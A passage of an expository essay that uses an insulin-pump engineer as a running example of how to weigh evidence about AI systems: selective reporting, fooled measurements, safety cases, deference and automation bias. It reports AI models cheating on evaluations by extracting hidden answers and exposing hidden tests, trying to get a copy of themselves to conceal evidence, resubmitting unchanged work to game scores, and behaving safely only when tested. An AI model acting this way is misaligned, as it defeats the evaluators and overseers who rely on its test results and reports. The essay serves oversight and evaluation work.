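The 3/*n* rule also holds only if the engineer draws her trials from the conditions of real use. Her simulation doesn't include patients who take a hot shower before a sensor reading. If none of the virtual patients has kidney disease, a clean result is no evidence about users who do, however many days it covers. She could fix part of this by drawing test cases from version 4's records and adding extra cases for rare, high-risk groups, whose results she should report separately. But those records can't show how people will behave once a pump corrects their blood sugar after meals, and some may stop counting carbohydrates.

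*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes failures in a model that OpenAI trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw these failures during limited internal use, after the company's existing tests had missed them. Because the model worked on each task for so long, it had more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. This was a sensible response, and it was possible because the first users were a small group whose access OpenAI could withdraw.

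### Missing results

If the AI system ran ten simulations and reported only the one with no failures, the 3/*n* bound would be wrong even though every number in the report was true.

The economist Paul Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that a reader can sometimes defeat this kind of selection by being sceptical. In his model, a seller knows how good a product is and can either prove it or keep quiet, but can't lie. Suppose products score from 0 to 10, with every score equally likely. If buyers assume that a product with no published score is average, at 5, then every seller with a 6 or better will publish. The unpublished scores then run from 0 to 5 and average 2.5, so sellers with a 3, 4 or 5 do better by publishing too. That leaves 0, 1 and 2, which average 1, so the 2s publish, and then the 1s. In the end only sellers with a 0 stay silent, so buyers are right to assume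 that a product with no published score is a 0.

The engineer can read the report on version 5 this way. It gives a single average for all patients, who were in the healthy range 74% of the time. The simulation tracks each patient separately, so the AI system could easily produce a figure for children. If she asks for that figure and doesn't get it, she should assume it is bad.

This reasoning fails when sellers may have an innocent reason for silence. Suppose half of all sellers never tested their product, and buyers can't tell which. A product with no score might then be untested, and untested products are worth 5 on average. By the same steps as before, buyers end up valuing a product with no score at about 4.1, so every seller with a score of 4 or less can hide among the untested. Sellers also then have a reason to skip tests they expect to fail.

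It also breaks down if the reader doesn't notice that something is missing, or if the seller can invent results or has a good reason to keep them private. All of this applies to evidence about AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their systems are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Readers can't hold a missing result against a company if nobody has agreed which results to expect.

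Cotra would like outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can form their own view and judge the investigators. Companies will still want to protect trade secrets, but a contract can let investigators disclose what evidence is missing. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms on which Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, began work inside OpenAI in November 2026. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo will list the questions it couldn't assess. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something its employees told Apollo, Apollo can disclose the refusal. These terms give readers a better chance of knowing whether a question was never investigated or was investigated but the findings can't be published.

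The pump engineer has a simpler remedy, because she controls the tests. She can list every test before anyone runs it and have each run recorded in a log that the AI system can't edit. If the list has ten simulations and the report has only one, she will know that nine are missing from the report.

### When the measurement is wrong

Even complete results are no use if the instrument is wrong, and an AI system that searches for good results may find ways to make the instrument wrong. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an extreme case. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault by controlling the doors and other machinery, and people approve its plans by looking at predicted footage from the vault's cameras. The footage will look good if the diamond is safe, but also if a screen showing a picture of the diamond is put in front of each camera. If the system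 searches through enough plans for ones that look good, it may choose one in which every camera still shows the diamond after it has been taken.

Extra cameras are harder to fool, but a more capable system may be able to fool them too. Christiano and colleagues ask whether people could train the system to report what it knows, since it probably had to work out what would happen to the diamond to predict the pictures. But people can only mark its answers when they know the truth themselves. In those cases, a system that reports what really happened gives the same answers as one that reports what a person watching the cameras would believe, so training rewards both equally. The two systems' answers differ only when the cameras are wrong, which is when people need the honest answer. Christiano and colleagues considered many training methods and found a way that each might fail.

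The pump could have a mild version of this fault without any intention to deceive. Sensor readings are noisy, so the software averages several together. Suppose the company develops version 5 by keeping whichever program records the fewest lows. A program that averages over a longer period will record fewer because it smooths out short dips, so the company will tend to choose it even though patients still have those dips. The engineer should measure the outcome with something that version 5 can't affect, such as laboratory tests of blood samples taken by nurses.

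METR (2026) found a real case of this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. It counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids as cheating, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it included code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests.

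METR then had to decide how to score the runs with cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Every row uses the same data. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if it had tried. It could also overestimate the model if METR's reviewers missed some of the cheating. Leaving out the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it learns most from.

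METR doesn't treat any of these figures as a robust measurement. Based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, it concluded that the model was probably not far beyond others on software and research tasks. That seems reasonable, but it means METR's main conclusion depended less on its own test than on prior knowledge and figures from the company it was evaluating. METR also discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. It says it changed no conclusions as a result, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

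An overseer can avoid part of this problem by deciding how to score cheating before she sees any results. Cheating should count as failure if she wants to know whether the system will do a job as instructed. If she wants to know how much damage it could do, she should worry about a system that can get past a test's rules, and the 270-hour figure may be more accurate.

### Systems that recognise a test

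Test results are evidence about real use only if the system behaves the same way in both. Some manufacturers have deliberately designed products to behave differently when tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. The tests accurately measured what the cars emitted during testing, but on the road the cars emitted far more than the law allowed.

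An AI model can end up doing something similar without anyone programming it to. METR saw that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI now recommends that developers track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits on this beyond which work can't continue.

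More tests of the same kind can't expose a system that behaves safely whenever it is tested. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is safe, a 45% chance that it is unsafe in a way that tests would reveal, and a 5% chance that it is unsafe only when it isn't being tested. Clean tests gradually rule out the second possibility but not the third, since a system of that kind passes every time. However many tests she runs, her confidence that the system is safe can't rise above 50/55, or about 91%, and she needs 99% to release it.

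To get further, the overseer needs evidence that would look different if the system were pretending. She can make tests hard to tell from real use, for example by replaying real work. She can also check a random sample of what the system does in ordinary use, where it has no reason to think it is being watched. Researchers can study the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. This works only if developers don't punish the model for incriminating reasoning, because it might then learn to omit the reasoning and continue the behaviour. METR counts OpenAI's restraint from such punishment among the company's better practices.

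METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. OpenAI's monitoring caught this, and OpenAI reported it, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR sees this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also catch more serious faults. If future models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

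Evidence can count against this argument if we separate how often a model misbehaves from how often the monitoring notices. A fall in either could reduce the number of reported incidents. The developer can tell them apart by planting faults and counting how many the monitoring catches. If it caught 95 out of 100 last year and still does, and reports have dropped, the model has probably improved. However, a capable model may hide its own faults better than people can hide planted ones. METR thinks that checking this requires deep access to a company's internal systems, and that a test shortly before release can't do it.

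### Joining evidence to argument

The engineer now has a proof, a simulation, a bench test, a list of assumptions and several doubts about each. She can combine them in a safety case, which is a type of assurance case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI developers and their regulators could use them too.

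Inferences connect the main claim to smaller claims, each of which rests on evidence. Defeaters are reasons the case might fail. A defeater can be a reason to think that a claim is false, or that the evidence doesn't support it even if it is true.

The engineer isn't close to being able to write a safety case for the release, so suppose that she tries one for the hospital trial. Her main claim is that none of the thirty adults will have blood sugar below 3 mmol/l for more than ten minutes. She infers this from four smaller claims:

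| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump delivers no more than the limit in any sixty minutes | Corrected Lean proof, and weighing what the motor pushes out | Somebody loads stronger insulin | The ward stocks only the standard strength |
| At the limit, a fall from 5 to 3 takes at least 40 minutes | The AI system's model | The model may be wrong | Nobody has one yet |
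| Nurses notice a fall before it becomes dangerous | A plan to measure blood sugar every hour | A 40-minute fall can begin and end between two measurements | Measure every ten minutes |
| Treatment works in time | The hospital's experience of giving glucose into a vein | The tube comes out | Keep a second one in place |

The defeater in the third row is serious. She had put the loss from a wrong version at only 0.25 because she assumed the nurses would notice any dangerous low, but they might miss one if they measure hourly. Her threshold of 20% was therefore too low for the trial as she had planned it. If the nurses measure every ten minutes instead, a patient whose blood sugar falls below 4 after 20 minutes will have a low reading by minute 30, which leaves ten minutes for the glucose to work.

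The case is unfinished until the second row has an answer. She could begin with a quarter of the dose limit, measure how fast blood sugar falls, and raise the limit only if the fall is as slow as the model predicts. The early stages of the trial would then produce the evidence needed for the later ones.

AI companies have begun to write such cases about their own work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" for this documentation, and accepts that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines cover only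 training, not release. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use and again before public release.

The parts of a case can depend on one another. Apollo is examining four such claims at OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi: training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, strong tests don't bring out subversion, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If the last claim is false, the clean record in tests and internal use is much weaker evidence, because nobody would have seen any attempts. An overseer with limited time should probably check that claim first.

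It is harder to say what a case about an advanced AI system should cover. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and naming the conditions in which it will operate. This is fairly easy for the pump. But he argues that with a highly capable AI system, engineers immediately run into unsolved scientific problems, and that it isn't clear their methods work. For example, OpenAI was running agents in an isolated test environment when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A case that drew its boundary at the edge of that environment would have left out Hugging Face.

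### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, has long argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. If you ask people to show that a system is safe, they will look for evidence that it is. She would rather ask them to find ways it could be unsafe.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had missed the danger and had generally assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years.

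Defenders reply that a good safety case includes a search for its own faults. Defeaters serve this purpose, as does the search for doubts that Bloomfield and Rushby ask for. OpenAI's guidelines assign the search to someone who did not write the case, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. That person must look for holes in the case, estimate the risk independently, and write a dissent, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the training run. If a new discovery, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case, OpenAI should be ready to pause every run that depends on the case.

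This is better than asking one team to argue for its own project. But the dissenter and the leaders with a veto all work for a company that wants the training run to go ahead, and someone who writes a dissent every month may come to treat it as a formality. A dissenter can also write down only the flaws she thinks of. Thezvi has a related worry about OpenAI's list of safeguards in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He thinks the list is good, but is uneasy about trying to enumerate the risks, and doubts that completing the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

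Cotra proposes that outside investigators spend less effort testing the claims in a company's safety case and more effort forming hypotheses about what could go wrong and gathering evidence on them, as scientists do. This suits a field where nobody yet knows which claims a safety case should contain. A safety case is still needed, because somebody eventually has to approve or refuse the run and must have an argument that connects the evidence to that decision. The investigators' findings can go into the case as evidence, and unfavorable findings can also go into the dissent.

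The pump engineer can easily test her dissenter by adding five mistakes she knows about, such as the hourly measurements, to the case for the hospital trial before she hands it over. A dissenter who finds only one of the five has probably also missed most of the mistakes she doesn't know about.

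## Accepting proposals that cannot be checked

Suppose the AI system next proposes that pumps for young children should keep blood sugar slightly higher at night, because this would protect the children's memory in middle age. Nobody can prove such a claim in Lean. The argument draws on thousands of papers, and each specialist the engineer consults can follow only part of it. A trial could compare the two settings, but today's five-year-olds won't reach middle age for another forty years. High blood sugar also damages the eyes and kidneys over time, so she can't accept the proposal merely as a precaution.

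An overseer who can't judge a proposal can still ask whether she has good reason to trust the system that made it. AI safety researchers have thought about this question a lot, because they expect developers to face it when an AI system says that its more capable successor is safe. Bowkis and colleagues explain that nobody can count on learning from mistakes in that case. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the ether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to give it up. Their mistake did little harm, but a developer who wrongly concludes that an AI system is safe may release it before anyone finds the error.

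### What the system would have to be like

Redwood Research sets two conditions for safe deference. The system must not be scheming, and it must be competent and faithful on tasks that are hard to check. The second condition means that it tries to do what its overseers want even when they couldn't tell whether it had, and that it has good judgement in subjects where it rarely finds out whether it was right. A system can meet either condition without the other, since a well-meaning system may have poor judgement and a scheming one may have excellent judgement. Redwood Research mostly discusses the second condition and assumes that people deal with scheming separately.

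Redwood Research suggests aiming for a system that matches the best human safety researchers in ability, judgement and effort. One objection is that these researchers disagree about some of the most important questions, so many of them must be wrong. Redwood Research replies that several thoughtful people who disagree enormously would probably all do well enough. It says their errors might make the work five times slower, but experiments would settle many of the disputes. It adds that any plan relying on human researchers has the same problem.

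This is convincing for errors that waste time, but less so for a single irreversible misjudgement, such as approving a dangerous successor.

### The basin of good deference

The first system doesn't have to be perfect if it is good enough to make its successors better. Redwood Research calls the range of such systems the "Basin of Good Deference". Small flaws can be corrected in later systems, but larger ones may not be, much as a ball in a bowl rolls back after a small push but goes over the rim after a harder one.

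Suppose, as an invented example, that a system gets a share *f* of its important decisions wrong and the successor it builds gets a share 10*f*² wrong.

| First system | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 12% | 14% | 21% | 43% |

Under this rule the rim is at 10%. A developer whose first system was wrong 8% of the time could hand over the work and get better results over time, but starting at 12% would end in disaster. To know which side a system is on, the developer would have to measure its error rate to within a few percentage points on decisions that nobody can check.

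Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but unsure how it works or how easily a system could get into it. If it doesn't exist, people could still hand over other tasks, but not the task of making later systems trustworthy. Redwood thinks the more plausible worry is that the basin exists but is very hard to reach. Improving a successor's judgement is itself an open-ended task that people can't check well, so reaching the basin depends on the same kind of work that is in doubt.

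Staying in the basin also takes effort that a developer could have spent on making systems more capable. Redwood Research thinks this might take almost no effort, or ten times as much as the capability work itself. It still guesses that, after a good start, the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a modest lead over outside dangers, perhaps a month. That figure is a personal estimate, and it assumes a good start, which nobody yet knows how to confirm.

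### The weakest system that is good enough

Redwood Research thinks developers who defer to an AI should choose a system only slightly more capable than the work requires. More capable systems are more likely to scheme, harder to oversee on any given task, and more dangerous if stolen. Speed is a poor reason to wait for a more capable system, since one that only matched top experts might work thirty times as fast as they do. It could use some of the time this saves to study whether to hand over to a stronger successor.

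Suppose a weaker system has a 5% chance of scheming and, if it isn't scheming, an 85% chance of having good enough judgement. The chance that it isn't scheming and has good enough judgement is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81%. For a stronger system with a 20% chance of scheming and, if it isn't scheming, a 95% chance of good enough judgement, the figure is 76%, so the weaker system is the better choice. But if the stronger system's chance of scheming were only 10%, its figure would be about 86%, and it would be the better choice. Redwood Research expects these risks to still be hard to estimate when the decision has to be made.

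It also doubts whether anyone knows which abilities the work requires. Deference might require a system that learns from a few examples as well as the best human experts do. Such a system could train on far more data than a person meets in a lifetime, so even the weakest system sufficient for the work might soon be much more capable than any human. Redwood Research guesses that this ability isn't necessary, but says that deference would look substantially less attractive if it were.

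### Proof, experiment and judgement

How much an overseer has to take on trust depends on the work. Carlsmith divides AI safety research by how people can evaluate it. They can evaluate some of it with formal methods, such as a proof that a program never sends data off a computer. They can evaluate much more by experiment, for example by deliberately hiding a fault in a model and checking whether a new method finds it. The rest, which he calls conceptual research, includes questions like what we can learn about much more capable systems from a test on today's.

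Conceptual research is the hardest to hand over because no proof checker or experiment can show that an answer is wrong, so people can evaluate it only by thinking about it. Carlsmith points out that people already disagree about which existing safety research is good. Reviewers also tend to know that a human colleague was trying to get the work right and not just to please them, but they may have much less evidence that an AI system was doing the same.

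Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful. If AI systems can safely do much of the experimental work, they can use it to improve how people evaluate everything else, for instance by testing which forms of debate help judges most.

Experiments also require conceptual judgement. Bowkis and colleagues note that someone has to decide what a test measures, how much evidence it gives about the property people care about, and how to combine it with other results. In their example, ten papers that each suggest a system is safe all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, so someone has to judge the theory as well as the experiments.

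The engineer can divide the memory proposal in the same way. Lean can confirm that the new code keeps to the night-time target, and a trial can show how much higher blood sugar actually goes. The proposal also depends on whether studies of adults and animals are evidence about a five-year-old's memory at forty-five, which is a matter of judgement.

### Trusting a record on easier questions

If the AI system has an excellent record on questions that people can check, such as those about insulin, its defenders could argue that it is probably right about memory too.

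Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged this kind of inference in the comments on Clymer (2025), *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* He asked how people who can't tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones could be justified in trusting an AI system's arguments. Suppose a foundation believes that human-level AI will arrive around 2050, and wants to train a system to tell it if this belief is groundless. If its judges always give the prize to essays that reassure them, training on their verdicts will produce a system that reassures them too.

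Clymer answered with a scheme of small steps. Developers would train a system to imitate a careful researcher doing three months of work. Copies of that system would build and check one that could do six months of work, and so on up to decades. No system would have to judge anything far beyond its own ability. Another commenter objected that many problems can't be split into shorter pieces, and that the organisation Ought had tried roughly this without success. Clymer conceded that the scheme was probably very inefficient and said he had meant it as an illustration.

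He actually expects developers to train systems mostly on problems with known answers, then add some training on problems that are hard to check. They could watch how a system changes its views when it gets new evidence. If it did so as reasonably as the most reasonable people, and wasn't scheming, he would trust the conclusions it reached after long reasoning. This at least gives an overseer something to observe, but she would be observing it on questions she understands, so she would still be relying on the inference that Yudkowsky questioned.

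The inference assumes that the same abilities produce good answers to both kinds of question, and that the system tries equally hard on both. It also assumes that training has taught the system to give correct answers rather than merely satisfy whoever marks them. As in the example of the guarded diamond, a perfect record on questions people can mark can't show which of the two it learned.

An overseer can test the inference on questions that her judges can't mark but someone else can. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that only specialists can check, and finished research that is too recent for the AI system to have seen in training. Redwood Research also suggests using unpublished research that organisations have completed.

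The engineer could collect 200 questions from medical trials that have ended but haven't reported. She would ask several versions of the AI system to predict the results and explain why. Programmers with no medical training would pick the version whose answers seemed best, and the trial investigators would then mark the answers. If the version they picked was also right most often, weak judges would have selected a good system. She could repeat the test with nurses and then with diabetes specialists as judges, to see how much the chosen version's accuracy depends on what the judges know.

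If the chosen version was right 85% of the time with programmers as judges, 88% with nurses and 90% with specialists, the judges' expertise would make little difference. She could then reasonably hope for about 85% on a question that none of them understands. If the figures were 55%, 75% and 90%, she should expect very little accuracy on such a question. Either way she would be extrapolating, because somebody was eventually able to answer every question in the test. Redwood Research would like graphs of this kind for AI systems in general, but doubts that the measurements will be so clear.

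A scheming system can defeat this test, like ordinary tests, by answering dishonestly only when nobody can check the answer. Hiding the correct answers from the judges doesn't prevent this if the system can guess that someone else has them.

Clymer thinks researchers can learn to detect scheming and find ways of training that avoid it. A commenter asked what they would do after detecting it, since training the system until the detector stops flagging it may only produce a better schemer. Clymer suggested training against one detector and using a different one to check whether the scheming had gone. That would help if the two detectors miss different things. The commenter replied that researchers mostly won't know whether they have removed the scheming or only the signs of it. Both regard this as the main problem, and Clymer didn't claim to have solved it.

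### The same model on two kinds of research

Two studies from the summer of 2026 show that the same AI model can perform differently depending on whether people fix the measure of success in advance. Both mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model no longer resembles what it can handle. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and further credit for experiments to write a paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

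The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented computers that kept crashing. Their initial ideas also resembled the authors' own. But they gave up their most ambitious aims within about ten hours, after small tests on narrow data, and never started again. The agent working on the second question tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

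The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had invented or hidden results to make a paper look better, so the agents failed in judgement, not honesty. An overseer who knew only that the agents were honest and could program well would have expected better papers.

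Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol showed most of the same faults, though the study reports no score from the original authors for the rerun.

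Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave the model a different kind of research task. Teams of five agents tried to train small AI models out of ten bad habits, such as deceiving people, flattering them, or obeying disguised harmful requests. Each team worked on one habit for up to 48 hours. An agent could test each method it proposed by training the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program then scored the result.

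Each method was scored on three to five tests by the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that it closed. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so agents couldn't succeed by neglecting a test. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%.

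The top-scoring methods for all ten habits also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw. Selected methods kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they did better than the untrained models in almost every case.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the habits, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison.

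People had made this work checkable before it began. They had chosen the habits and written down how to measure them, so nobody had to decide afterwards whether a result was interesting. They kept one hidden test where the agents couldn't reach it. Each agent also had to describe its method before it saw the result, and another AI system compared the description with the code. Even so, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model for another chance at a higher score.

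None of this checks whether the tests measure what matters. In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 made training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a set of simulated conversations, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had used those conversations as its target, so this score is weaker evidence than the score on the hidden test in the main experiment. Chen and colleagues add that there are no tests for rare or unknown faults, so an automated researcher has no target to optimize for.

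The two studies differ in their tools and subjects as well as in how they measured success, so they can't show that checkability alone explains the difference in results. They are still a good reason not to infer one kind of ability from the other. If the engineer's AI system has a good record of improving scores that she chose, she has learned little about how well it would choose the scores itself.

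### Whether to defer at all

The case for deferring anyway starts with the risks of refusing. Carlsmith worries that AI systems will greatly speed up the development of more powerful AI while safety work still depends on slow and scarce human researchers. Redwood Research argues that a developer who holds back may leave the decision to a less careful one. It says that if little enough time is left, even deferring to a system that is probably scheming could make sense as a last resort.

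Suppose a developer thinks that deferring has a 60% chance of going well, and that refusing would leave matters to a rival with a 40% chance. Deferring is then the better choice, although 60% is still terrible odds. The rival makes refusing worse without making the system more trustworthy, so the developer needs good evidence about the rival from a source other than the system that made the proposal. The rival may be reasoning in the same way. If both would have a 90% chance after waiting two years, each is giving the other a reason to accept much worse odds.

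The loss from refusing a proposal can also fall mainly on the developer. Redwood Research imagines company leaders who would rather accept a 30% risk of an AI takeover for a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves than take a safe path with only a 20% chance of building it. An overseer who is told that the loss from refusing is too great should ask who would bear it.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that on several plausible ethical views, a way of making decisions is good if the decisions are good, whether or not people had a say in them. If so, people lose nothing important by handing decisions to a wiser system. But they would still need some reason to believe that the system is wiser, and they lack one on questions where they cannot check its answers.

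People who would rather wait can accept much of this. Redwood Research itself calls deferring in a rush hugely risky and would much prefer more time. Carlsmith wants developers to restrain the growth of AI capabilities, though he doubts that the world could keep up a long pause. Waiting is worth more if people can use the time, for example to run tests with withheld answers or find better ways of detecting scheming, and less if others use it to build something more dangerous.

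The engineer's decision is easier, because no rival will harm the children if she waits. But if the AI system is right, waiting will leave some of them with poorer memory at forty-five than they could have had.

She might look for a smaller decision that she can reverse. For example, she could allow the higher setting for one year, for families who agree to it, with regular eye examinations. Doctors already know roughly what a year of slightly raised blood sugar does to a child, so she can limit the possible harm without trusting the AI system's argument. She shouldn't rely on the system's claim that the decision is reversible, which may be as hard to check as the proposal.

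The year's results would provide no evidence about memory in middle age. At the end of the year, she would have the same uncheckable argument and perhaps some clean eye examinations, and renewing for another year would seem as harmless as the first approval. After ten renewals, the children would have spent ten years at the higher setting. She could switch the pumps back that evening, but that wouldn't undo any damage to their eyes. So when she first approves the setting, she has to limit the total time it can be used, not only the time until the next review.

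## Writing an acceptance rule that people can follow

A limit on how long children's pumps stay at the higher setting works only if somebody still enforces it after ten clean eye examinations. The engineer needs written rules for such decisions. The people who apply them will be busy and will have seen the AI system be right many times. Experiments on how people take advice from AI give some idea of what they will do.

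### How people use AI recommendations

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

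| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The product was fictitious, and a real one would probably make fewer errors, so the exact figures may not carry over. A lower error rate could also make radiologists less watchful. The engineer's colleagues have seen a longer run of good suggestions than these radiologists did, since none of the AI system's forty earlier proposals led to a recall.

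*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar result from a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than having no advice. The review also reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to check, which is when an overseer most needs to be careful.

People can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have access to it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*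 reports that a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement, and suggests that doctors may gain more with training in using AI.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed more than 100 experiments and compared people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). It tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

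*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that this review found no overall effect in the studies from 2022 and 2023. An update from October 2026 doesn't support reading that as a sign that the problem was fading. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. If scores typically varied by 10 points, that would be a loss of 3.5 points.

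AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results also varied widely between experiments. Still, the engineer shouldn't assume that adding her signature makes a decision more accurate. If the AI system is the better judge of some kinds of question, her review could lower average accuracy on them. Her review could still be worth having, because average accuracy gives every error equal weight, and stopping one lethal version matters more than wrongly rejecting ten harmless improvements.

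Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the pump case well, because Lean can check the steps of a proof and a nurse knows what patients do after a hot shower.

### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI system's explanation helps someone decide whether to accept its answer only to the extent that it lets them verify that answer. Suppose an AI system says that a maze has a way out. If it draws the path, you can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. If it says instead that its answer depended mostly on the upper left corner of the maze, you have learned something about the system, but you still have to solve the maze yourself or trust the answer.

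Fok and Weld looked at 29 tests of explanations in earlier studies. In five, people could use the explanation to verify the answer, and each time people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they didn't. The remaining three were unclear, because people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known, and five cases are not many. The 2026 update found that people gained more from AI when it explained itself, but this does not necessarily contradict their claim, because the update compares people using AI with people working alone. Explanations could produce the larger gain just by persuading people to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were.

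In the maze, a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no way out. Similarly, by adding up the doses, the engineer can easily confirm that a dosing schedule breaks the hourly limit, but no single schedule can establish that the limit always holds, so she needs the proof for that.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations given to people who could also see the evidence. Each of the 208 participants received eight factual claims. Each claim came with an AI system's verdict on whether it was true, the system's stated certainty, and two documents the system had used. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or ask for more research. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the system's uncertainty, and a third got no explanation.

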